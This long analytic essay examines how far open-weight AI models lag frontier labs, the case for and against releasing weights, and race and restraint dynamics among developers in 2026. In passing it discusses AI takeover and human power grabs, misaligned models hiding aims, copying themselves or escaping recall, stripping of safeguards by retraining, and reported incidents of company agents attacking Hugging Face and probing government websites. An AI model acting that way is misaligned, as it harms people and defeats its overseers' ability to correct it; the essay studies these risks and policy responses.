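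The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. The higher one comes from simulated company networks, which a model must break into step by step without help. GLM-5.2 only matched Claude Opus 4.5 on these, a model released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests.

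AISI cautions that the four-month figure does not predict how soon open models will match the large jumps in hacking ability that it saw in two closed models in April 2026. A joint test with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), gives some idea of the distance. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the results for Kimi K3, the best open model at hacking at the time:

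| Test | Leading US models | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score on exploiting 41 flaws in the Chrome browser | 76.2% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| Flaws exploited to gain full control | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Average steps completed in a 32-step network attack | 28.5 | 17 | 11 |

The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards for the test, so ordinary customers could not have used those abilities in full. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release. A follower can evidently be close on average but much further behind in a skill that matters for attack and defence.

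By October 2026 the lag in hacking was no shorter. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch's hacking index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch's index differs from AISI's set of tests, so this result does not show that the lag had grown since July. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a similar lag, about seven months, in a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. Defenders can also use these months to prepare.

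### The leaders keep overtaking each other

The leading closed developers are much closer to one another than to the open-weight followers. On the scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026, Google took first place from OpenAI in November 2025, lost it in December, regained it in February 2026 and lost it again in March. Some of these changes are within the margin of error. On Epoch AI's earlier scores, for instance, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was still ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in December. GPT-4 has held first place the longest, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) noted in July.

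*Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, by thezvi, reports that in late November 2026 Fable 5.2, at its most expensive setting, led Artificial Analysis's main index. At the next setting down, the leading models tied at 62.

Frequent changes at the top are good evidence that no developer has yet made its lead permanent, but the same companies may not stay in contention. In August 2026, six months after Google held first place, forecasters at Sentinel gave it a 9.6% chance of having one of the top three models on Epoch's index at the end of the year.

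### What public scores leave out

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. If a company uses a better model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it, its real lead is longer than the measured one. Sentinel reported in August that Anthropic would not release a system it called "Model 2". Followers can hold models back too, and the same report described a Chinese company that was delaying the release of its weights because of the risk of hacking. When both sides do this, the effects on the measured lead partly cancel out, but nobody outside the companies knows by how much.

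The scores also leave out computing capacity. A model's score measures roughly how well one copy works. A developer's power also depends on how many copies it can run and for how long. If two developers have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, that developer can run ten times as many copies for research, hacking or weapons design.

Developers with very different resources can build models with similar scores. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, though this figure is speculative, and that Moonshot used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ to train Kimi K2.5, less than a ninth as much. Kimi K2.5 scored only about two points lower. Followers can therefore get close to the leader with much less compute, but the leader still has the larger stock of chips after training ends.

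Extra computing can matter more than a few months of progress. In a Lyptus Research study that The Decoder described, OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex could handle hacking tasks that take a human about 3.1 hours, and tasks of 10.5 hours when it was allowed to read and write five times as much text. The record computing capacity for a single data centre has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), so a developer whose largest site is seven months behind the record has about half as much computing power there.

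### When a small lag becomes decisive

If capability doubles every T months, a leader that is L months ahead is

2^(L/T)

times as capable as its follower. Here "capability" has to mean something that can double, such as the length of task a model can finish or the amount of research it can do. Index points will not serve. The Lyptus study gives a real example. The length of hacking task that the best models could handle had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, and open models were also about 5.7 months behind, so the closed models could handle tasks about twice as long.

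The table applies the formula to lags within the measured range.

| Lag | Capability doubles every 12 months | Every 4 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 1.3 times ahead | 2 times | 16 times |
| 7 months | 1.5 times | 3.4 times | 128 times |
| 10 months | 1.8 times | 5.7 times | 1,024 times |

Errors in measuring the lag matter far more when progress is fast. Suppose the measured lag is four months but the true lag is six. The leader's actual capability advantage is then 2.8 times rather than 2 times if capability doubles every four months, but 64 times rather than 16 times if it doubles every month.

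None of these multiples is automatically decisive. Christiano doubts that a 1,000-fold rise in productivity would let one company outweigh the world's militaries. If he is right, even the ten-month lead with monthly doubling might not be enough. A smaller multiple might be enough for a government that already has an army, or for a developer that finds a way to disable its rivals' computers. The leader also needs time to use its advantage, and four months, though plenty for a cyberattack, is very little for building factories and weapons.

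Whether a lead lasts depends on the shape of growth as well as its speed. Buterin contrasts three shapes. Under exponential growth, a follower with a fixed lag always has the same fraction of the leader's capability. Under faster-than-exponential growth, each doubling takes less time than the last, so the same lag leaves the follower with a shrinking fraction. Under step growth, the leader jumps ahead and then levels off, and the follower eventually makes the same jump and catches up. A step is dangerous only if the leader can do something irreversible before then.

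### Whether AI research lets the leader pull away

Faster-than-exponential growth could come from AI that does AI research. A simple model shows what this would take. Let A be a developer's capability, and suppose that it grows at the rate

k × A^p

where k stands for resources such as chips and staff, and p for how strongly better AI speeds up further progress. A low p means that new ideas get harder to find almost as fast as AI gets better at finding them. Suppose the leader starts at 2, the follower at 1, and both have the same k.

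- If p is 0.5, the leader is at about 108 when the follower reaches 100, so its advantage has almost vanished.
- If p is 1, growth is exponential, and the leader is at 200 when the follower reaches 100.
- If p is 2, the leader is already at 38 when the follower reaches 1.9, which makes it 20 times as capable.

In all three cases the follower stays the same number of months behind because it takes the same path later. The leader's advantage in capability can therefore keep growing even if the lag holds steady at four months.

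The lag changes if the two developers have different resources or if one learns from the other. Suppose a follower starts four months behind and, because it has fewer chips, progresses at 80% of the leader's pace. After a year it is 6.4 months behind, measured at the leader's pace (4 + 12 × 0.2). Tom's Hardware reports that tighter American rules on renting chips may be slowing Chinese developers in this way. It also mentions an estimate that their lag could grow to nine months, but gives no clear source for it.

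Copying can help developers that are behind catch up. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a better one, which saves it much of the work of discovery. An American official has accused Moonshot of doing this with an Anthropic model, but several leading Chinese laboratories deny relying on the method. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Moonshot's Kimi K3 did well on general tests and poorly at hacking, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests and a copier would get few good answers to them. That explanation is plausible but unproven.

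If followers rely on copying, the leader's choices partly determine how far behind they are. A developer can make its outputs harder to learn from, as Anthropic has tried to do, or stop offering its best model to outsiders. Even if the lag is small while leaders sell their best systems, it could grow just when those systems become most useful for research.

Public models so far show no clear sign that AI-run research has let one developer pull far ahead of the others. Epoch's top score rose by 6 points a year for models without reasoning and by 14 points a year once reasoning models arrived, but that faster rate has since held steady. The leading companies were still almost level in November 2026, and the lag of open models has changed by no more than a few months since 2023.

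The public record is much weaker evidence about what happens next. A straight line on the index could reflect exponential growth or something faster, because nobody knows how much more research each extra point allows. The first effects of AI-run research would also appear inside the company doing it, perhaps months before it released anything. The public record cannot yet be used to test Davidson's estimate of a sudden leap, which concerns the period after full automation. To see such a lead forming, outsiders would need to know how good the unreleased models are, how much computing power the company gives them, and how much faster its research has become.

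## What releasing model weights does and does not equalise

Publishing a model's weights is the most direct way to shrink the leading developer's advantage, because it gives the same system to people who could not have built it. But it doesn't give them the developer's computing power to run it, and the developer may already be training a successor.

### OpenAI's founding argument

OpenAI began as a non-profit organisation that meant to share its work. In its founding announcement of 11 December 2015, it called for AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible" (OpenAI, 2015). *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement that day with a more cautious ending, "as is possible safely". Much of the later argument is about how widely AI can be distributed safely.

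The journalist Steven Levy asked OpenAI's co-chairs, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, whether sharing their AI would help Dr Evil. Altman answered that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, so many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor too. He was more worried about one AI vastly stronger than the rest, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr Evil got hold of it. Spreading AI widely is a hedge because nobody has to know in advance who the bad actor will be. It works if the decent majority have AI of similar strength, the AI obeys them, and defending is not much harder than attacking.

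The blogger Scott Alexander replied six days later in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015). He imagined an elite in 1920 that fears a monopoly on atomic weapons, so it designs a bomb that anyone can make from car parts and sends the instructions to every household. No country gets a monopoly, but a badly built bomb destroys half the planet, and the other half is gone within a week.

Alexander worried about two hypothetical developers, Dr Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If Dr Good publishes his discoveries before he has finished testing, Dr Amoral can download them and switch the system on, so the most careless person in the world determines how soon it is used. Alexander accepted that openness would help if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it. But if AI went from the intelligence of a cow to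 far beyond that of humans in a month, giving everyone a copy would achieve little, because soon nobody would control any of the copies.

He worried less about concentrated power because he expected governments to stop a company long before it could rival them. His reasoning does not cover a government that itself uses AI to seize power, one of the dangers Davidson and colleagues later described.

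At least one of OpenAI's founders shared Alexander's main concern. Willison (2024) quotes an email in which Ilya Sutskever warned that open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous with an overwhelming amount of hardware to build an unsafe AI. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal, but thought sharing was good for recruitment in the meantime.

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, agreed that openness makes it less likely that a small group will take control of the future. His main objection was that it also leaves developers less time for safety. If a safety mechanism takes six months to install, or makes the AI run a hundred times slower, a developer with a long lead can still use it, but one whose rivals have the same code would fall behind by doing so. *OpenAI makes humanity less safe* applied this objection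 to OpenAI, arguing that it had become a close competitor to DeepMind and was making it easier to create more competitors.

Bostrom saw benefits too. Outsiders might notice dangers that a developer's staff had overlooked, and developers who expected to share in a rival's success would have less reason to rush. He still tentatively concluded that a closer race would raise the risk of an existential catastrophe.

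### Why weights give away less than algorithms

Bostrom was mainly discussing the release of source code, algorithms and scientific ideas. A simple model in his paper shows how strongly shared ideas could level the competition. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and that each researcher finds any given idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, the chance that a team of n researchers has found all of them is

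(1 − e^(−rny))^k

If ry is 0.1 and k is 5 (invented values), a team of ten is about 13,000 times as likely to succeed as a lone researcher. If four of the five ideas are already public, the team is only about 6.6 times as likely to succeed, and a lone researcher could plausibly supply the last idea.

Alexander now thinks AI has turned out differently. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026), he explains that early critics, himself included, did not yet know how much AI would depend on computing power, training and scale. They pictured algorithms that could leak and make anyone who had them "their own frontier lab". He writes that people today can use an open-weight model but not improve on it, and he is now neutral about open weights. Hibbard (2016), who defended openness in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, had predicted in reply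 to Alexander's first essay that human-level AI would initially need large computing resources.

People can build on an open model by retraining it for a new task, connecting it to better tools, or using its answers to train another model. But the weights are only the result of training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that most releases leave out the training data and the software that produced the model. Building a better model from scratch takes both, along with skilled staff and a great many chips.

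### What a holder of weights gains and lacks

A customer of a closed service can lose access overnight if the supplier changes the model, bans the customer or obeys a government order. Someone who has the weights can keep using the model without anyone's permission. Hugging Face benefited from this when it investigated the July 2026 attack, because commercial models refused to examine the malicious code but an open model running on the company's own machines examined it. Governments also value this independence. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes an American national-security memorandum of June 2026 that requires agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or materially changing critical systems on their own.

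| | Customer of a closed service | Holder of open weights | Leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use that no supplier can withdraw | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom to retrain the model | Only as the supplier allows | Yes | Yes |
| Access to its internal workings | No | Yes | Yes |
| Many copies at once | As many as they can afford | As many as their chips can run | Very many |
| Means to train a successor | No | Only with much more computing power, data and skill | Yes |
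| The newest model | After release, with limits | Usually months later | Before release |

People who can download a model may not be able to run it. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Commey notes that Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators (specialised AI chips) to run it. A company with 640,000 suitable chips could run 10,000 copies at that minimum, while hardly any household could run one.

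Most people would have to rent the computing power, which can be cheap. Commey reports AISI's estimate that a hacking exercise of 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) would cost about $1.19 with the open DeepSeek V4-Pro, against roughly $85 for two closed Claude Opus models. These are advertised prices for the same amount of text, and the models are not equally good. Renters depend on a supplier again, though with open weights they can usually choose between several.

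### What release does to takeovers and power grabs

In a one-system takeover, the leader would have both a better model and more computing power. Multiplying the previous section's formula for a lead by C, the ratio of the leader's computing power to its rival's, gives a rough total:

2^(L/T) × C

Suppose capability doubles every four months (T = 4) and C is 50. If open release cuts the rival's lag (L) from 12 months to six, the leader's advantage falls from 400-fold (8 × 50) to about 140-fold (2.8 × 50). The formula treats ten copies as ten times as useful as one, which is wrong for many tasks, but a rival with the weights would still be far behind.

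As long as AI progress is gradual, releasing model weights makes a takeover by a single AI system somewhat harder, because more people have capable AI to resist it with. It does little against a developer that gets far ahead of the others with an unreleased model.

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander relies on the same lag for the opposite purpose. He argues that if closed models are aligned and open ones are dangerous, the closed models will have about six months to warn people and help them prepare. A longer lag would give people more time to prepare for a dangerous open model, but it would also make open models less useful against a dangerous closed one.

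How releasing weights affects a human power grab depends on who attempts it. An executive who tried to exploit his company's AI would face more resistance if courts, newspapers and rival firms had good models that he could not switch off. Researchers could also search a released model for hidden loyalties, but not a newer one he kept for himself.

Open weights are a better defence against a company that tries to seize power than against a government whose leader already commands soldiers and data centres. A closed supplier could refuse to serve people planning a coup, but nobody can cut off a president who has downloaded a model and removed its safeguards. Bostrom argued more generally that if openness gives everyone the same algorithms, computing power matters more, so influence tends to follow existing wealth and political power.

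### Mistakes that nobody can recall

A developer that withholds a model's weights can still release them later, but it cannot take them back after release. It also cannot rely on the safeguards it built into the released model. Tse and colleagues cite research in which training on a small number of harmful examples undid a model's safety training, and the model itself could supply the examples. Retraining on harmless data can also weaken safeguards by accident. Some methods for making a model forget dangerous knowledge failed after retraining on as few as ten unrelated examples. Only one skilled team has to remove the safeguards, because everyone else can download the altered version.

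Filtering dangerous material out of the training data seems to work better, because retraining cannot easily add knowledge that the model never had. But a user can still supply the missing information in a prompt or connect the model to a search tool.

Misalignment would be harder to deal with than missing safeguards. Suppose researchers discover a year after release that a model has hidden aims. The developer of a closed model could stop serving it or replace it for every customer. With open weights, every owner would have to act. If a million copies were running and owners shut down or corrected 99% of them, 10,000 would remain, and a model able to copy itself could add to that number. Keeping weights closed gives the developer a chance at a full recall, though a thief could still copy the weights or the AI could escape.

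Alexander nevertheless thinks people can wait for an early disaster before acting against misuse. He predicts in Astral Codex Ten that criminals will use open models to do billions of dollars of damage and governments will then ban such models, long before the internet collapses. He expects something similar with bioterrorism, because AI will make attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. He would not wait for a warning of an AI takeover, since a superintelligent system would hide its intentions until it was ready.

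A ban would stop new releases but leave the old models in circulation, so it would come in time only if those models could not yet help cause a catastrophe. An attack that serves as a warning would therefore have to happen early enough. If AI doubles bioterrorists' effectiveness every four months, they would go from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective in about nine doublings, or three years. If they strike at random, once every two years on average, the chance of no attack in those three years, and so no warning, is about 22%. If effectiveness doubles every month, the period shrinks to nine months and the chance rises to 69%. Alexander acknowledges this risk but thinks AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly.

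### Whom withholding delays

Supporters of open weights reply that keeping a model closed may hold back defenders more than sophisticated attackers. A foreign intelligence service might steal the weights or use an equivalent model from another country, while a small organisation trying to protect its computers might have no alternative. Commey builds a mathematical model of this problem with three groups: sophisticated adversaries, opportunistic attackers who use whatever is easy to get, and defenders.

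If the developer withholds its AI, each group may eventually find an adequate substitute. Let λ be the rate at which a group does so, which makes its average wait 1/λ years, and let q be how useful the AI is to that group. After t years, the expected capability that immediate release has added is

q × e^(−λt)

because e^(−λt) is the chance that the group would otherwise still have no substitute. The main condition is

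λ(adversaries) > λ(defenders)

When it holds, withholding gives adversaries an advantage in access over defenders. That alone does not make release the better policy.

Commey uses illustrative rates of 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, so without a release they would wait an average of about 1.05 and 1.43 years to get such a system. If the AI is equally useful to everyone (q = 1), after one year release has added 0.39 to the adversaries' capability and 0.50 to the defenders'. But it has added nearly 1.0 to the capability of opportunistic attackers, who have almost no other way to get one.

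Suppose that a unit of capability prevents 4 units of harm when defenders have it, but causes 2 when sophisticated adversaries have it and 1 when opportunists do. Release then prevents about 2.0 units of harm and causes about 1.8, so it is worthwhile only if the permanent harm from being unable to recall the AI is below roughly 0.2 units. Release looks even worse if defenders find substitutes faster than adversaries do. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for adversaries, it adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability as to the defenders'.

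A compromise is to give selected defenders the AI first and release it to everyone τ years later. If defenders put protection in place at a rate of μ per year, the chance that they finish before adversaries find a substitute and before public release is

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where λ is the adversaries' rate. With Commey's baseline values, a head start of 1.72 years succeeds about 72% of the time. If defenders are slow (μ = 0.5) and adversaries are fast (λ = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time.

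In the baseline, such a head start does slightly better than immediate release with safeguards. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of inputs. Immediate release with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, a head start in 31.3%, keeping the AI closed in 18.3%, and release with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. When he varied the inputs more widely, immediate release with safeguards and keeping the AI closed were almost tied. These percentages depend on which inputs he chose to try, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right.

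The calculation also assumes that the groups find substitutes independently, although a single foreign release could supply every group on the same day. More importantly for control, it treats AI as a tool that people use. It can account for the danger that a released system is itself misaligned only through the cost of irreversibility, which the analyst must choose. Someone who thinks such a system could help to disempower humanity would set that cost so high that the calculation would almost always favour keeping the system closed.

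### Kimi K3 and the July letter

American policymakers faced this choice in July 2026. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and offered it as a hosted service on 16 July, then published the weights on 27 July. Fortune (2026) reported that between those dates Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed a possible ban and shared an open letter in his first post on X.

Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) argues that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure and leaves critical technology in the hands of a few providers. Its signatories concede that a developer loses control of released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace, but they oppose a ban. They also want the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers and to invest in shared training data. These requests imply that weights alone will not put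 smaller developers on an equal footing.

About 25 companies signed at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Palantir. OpenAI and Anthropic did not (Park, *25 Tech Giants Defend Open-Weight AI. The Two Biggest Didn't Show*), and Noqta reported that Google had not signed either. By early August there were 235 signatories, including OpenAI (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). The list Microsoft published in August also includes Google, Amazon and SpaceX.

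Anthropic is not on the list. The company said it supported open-weight models without dangerous capabilities. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander calls that statement ambiguous because the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI, which make some of the leading Chinese open models, are not on the list either.

The number of signatures is weak evidence about safety. Many of the companies that signed sell chips, cloud computing or software that open models would make more valuable. Signing also doesn't oblige a company to publish its best system. OpenAI, for example, has released the weights of some models but keeps its most advanced ones on its own servers.

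Astral Codex Ten reports that by August some parts of the Trump administration leaned against open weights because of competition with China, but had not asked for a full ban. Earlier American policy had encouraged open models at home while restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Commey notes that chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a company from publishing one it has already trained. China supports open-source AI abroad and requires security assessments for some public AI services at home, but it cannot recall copies of models held in other countries.

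### Rules for deciding what to release

Chinese developers have begun to release some models more gradually. Z.AI cited the danger of misuse when it released GLM-5.3 in stages. It first let selected security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. In November 2026, Z.AI and the safety organisation Concordia AI published a general framework for such release decisions.

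Tse and colleagues' framework sorts models into three zones. A developer may fully release a green-zone model, because even maliciously altered versions would pose an acceptable risk. For a yellow-zone model, the developer stages the release or restricts access. If a model crosses a red line, the developer suspends its release.

A developer places a model by considering where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it could do after experts had modified it, and how much harm society could withstand. A model crosses a threshold when the first three factors together create more risk than society can withstand, so the same model might be acceptable one year and too dangerous another. The thresholds should be stricter for open models than for closed ones. Models well behind the best closed systems need lighter checks because they add little to what attackers can already get, but Tse and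 colleagues warn that the risks from many small releases can add up.

They give no formula for combining these judgements, which leaves the developer a lot of discretion. Z.AI releases open models itself, so it has a commercial interest in how developers use that discretion.

Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it more likely than closed release does. They would add it if such evidence appeared, and the red lines they borrow from an earlier framework already cover it. But they also explain that a flaw in a popular open model can spread into many products, and that nobody can make the owners install a fix. The same is true of misalignment. If strong evidence emerged that open release makes loss of control more likely, the models that provided it would already be in circulation.

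## Whether many competing labs check each other or race

Developers with similarly capable AI can audit one another's systems, as Davidson and colleagues hope. But each also has a reason to skip safety work that might make it lose the lead. Which effect is stronger depends on how much a developer gains by coming first, how much it can see of its rivals' progress, and whether it can respond when one of them speeds up.

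### A race that rewards cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. When µ is large, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

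A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than a rival's victory. The extra danger matters only if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so it costs the team ε/n. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

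s = µ / (e × n)

or complete safety if the result is above 1. With µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance rises to 80%. With more rivals, each team is less likely to win and so has less to lose by being reckless.

Doubling µ to 2 makes the race safer, but the number of teams, their enmity and their knowledge still affect the risk. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas.

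| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only its own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

When every team knows everyone's capability, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by e. With e = 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.5, but one that is 0.1 ahead chooses 0.1. Keeping developers equally capable therefore removes the lead that would let one of them be careful.

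More teams can also make the race safer. If each team knows only its own capability and µ is large, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. With µ = 6 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2.1% to 0.5%.

The model assumes that even the smallest advantage decides the race and that only the winner can cause a disaster. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, relaxes both assumptions. If luck plays a larger part, a team gains less by cutting corners on safety. Public knowledge of capabilities is then often safer than private knowledge, because teams that find they are far apart compete less. But if the losers' systems can also do harm, the race becomes more dangerous, because trailing teams tend to be less careful and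 every team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

There is a little experimental evidence that falling behind leads teams to develop AI less safely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports this effect, but the finding came from exploratory analyses of a short, artificial race. The players also risked only their own losses, whereas a real developer could harm everyone.

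### Restraint when rivals can respond

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, each team chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by letting two companies change speed at any time. In this model, safety research steadily raises the level of capability that people can handle. If the more advanced company goes above that level, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits.

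Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the companies' top speed. Let α be how strongly a company's own progress raises its profits, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and λ the danger of racing ahead of safety. The outcome depends on two thresholds:

- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), only racing is stable.
- If λ is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and mutual restraint are stable.
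- If λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable and all-out racing is not.

With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. At a danger of 0.7, each company would slow down if it expected the other to slow down, and race otherwise. At a danger of 1.2, a leader would gain by slowing for a while even if its rival never slowed.

Restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their best systems. A company that secretly breaks an agreement can build a lead before its rival notices, so at moderate levels of danger the agreement holds only if rivals learn of new systems quickly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, knowing about rivals' progress mostly makes things worse, because a team that learns a rival is close can only respond by cutting its own safety. When companies choose repeatedly, they can also use this knowledge to catch cheats, and fear of being caught helps keep them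 to the agreement.

The model has only two companies, and both know how dangerous the race is. In reality there are more companies, and their executives disagree about the danger. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies what happens as labs are added. In his model, each lab divides its computing power among serving customers, safety, and research on more capable AI. In his main scenario, labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most his model allows, when there are four. The chance of catastrophe rises from 53% with two labs to 75% with three and 81% with four.

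Adding a lab makes each one hurry more, because each bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has one more rival to win customers from. The exact figures deserve little weight, since Gan took the 75% from another group's scenario and adjusted the model until three labs chose 50%. When he assumed instead that each added lab brings its own danger, labs did not always race harder as their number grew, but the total risk still rose in the cases he calculated, which ranged from one lab to five.

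Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also find that dividing an industry's resources among more companies shifts effort from safety to speed. Above a critical number, companies keep racing even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off, because each would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and so still prefers to try to win.

The two models differ on how much one careful lab can achieve. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues think rivals should slow down if one company convincingly commits to caution. In Gan's scenario, when one of three labs almost stops its capability research, the others cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but it would fall to 6% if all three labs followed the same rule.

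Gan also finds a case in which openness would slow the race. If every lab published its capability discoveries immediately, none could get ahead, so none would gain customers by hurrying. Bostrom warned that openness leaves less time for safety because other developers could use shared discoveries to overtake a careful leader. That could not happen in Gan's ideal case, because every new discovery would be shared too. Publishing a model's weights months after training it, while keeping newer research private, does not meet the condition of immediate sharing.

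### Racing and restraint in 2026

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 is good evidence that close rivals make a developer less willing to pause development. The company dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Under this policy, Anthropic has no commitment to pause once a competitor catches up.

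Employees of the leading labs then asked for a way out of the race. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that more than 1,200 of them had signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier" by July, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research, but did not call for an immediate pause. Some still had doubts. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked reaction in a crisis.

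Some labs have temporarily paused some of their training. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company paused part of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks. *Path to Astra* reports that OpenAI also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August. Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In late September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had again paused training of its latest models, after agents probed American government websites.

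These pauses show that a company can stop some of its work even when its rivals are close. But they followed failures in the companies' own systems, and those with a known length lasted only weeks. The pauses are weak evidence that a lab would stop for months because of a danger that had not yet appeared.

On 12 September Amodei called for a longer slowdown in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* reports his view that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to improve safety. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside the labs, then agreeing on industry standards, then coordinating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported him.

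Their companies kept releasing products. International Business Times' *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok* lists several launches in early October, including Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Haiku is a cheap model, so its release is weak evidence that the race at the frontier is speeding up. The November releases are better evidence. Mowshowitz's *AI #196* reports that OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2 by late that month, and that early users thought highly of Google's new Gemini Neon.

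On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Each company promised internal safety controls, a team to check that they work, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary, carries no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

Gan thinks audits will not slow the race, because each lab would still gain as much as before by hurrying. In his main scenario, if audits persuaded every lab to devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5%, the labs would also speed up their capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only to about 54%. With the same safety effort and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4%.

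Labs have made more progress on outside evaluators. In October, Anthropic gave six researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, office space, company laptops and nearly the same access as its own risk staff. METR can publish its findings without permission, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic may ask it to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, and METR may say publicly if it disagrees.

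OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues they fall short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. OpenAI also published figures on how its models' ability to predict text had improved during initial training. It asked other labs to do the same and suggested using the figures to monitor the pace of progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, such openness about internal progress makes an agreement easier to keep.

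### What rivalry brings to light

The evaluator agreements show how competition can raise standards. Altman matched Amodei's pledge the same day, and outsiders could then compare what the two companies delivered. A single developer would have had no rival to match or be compared with.

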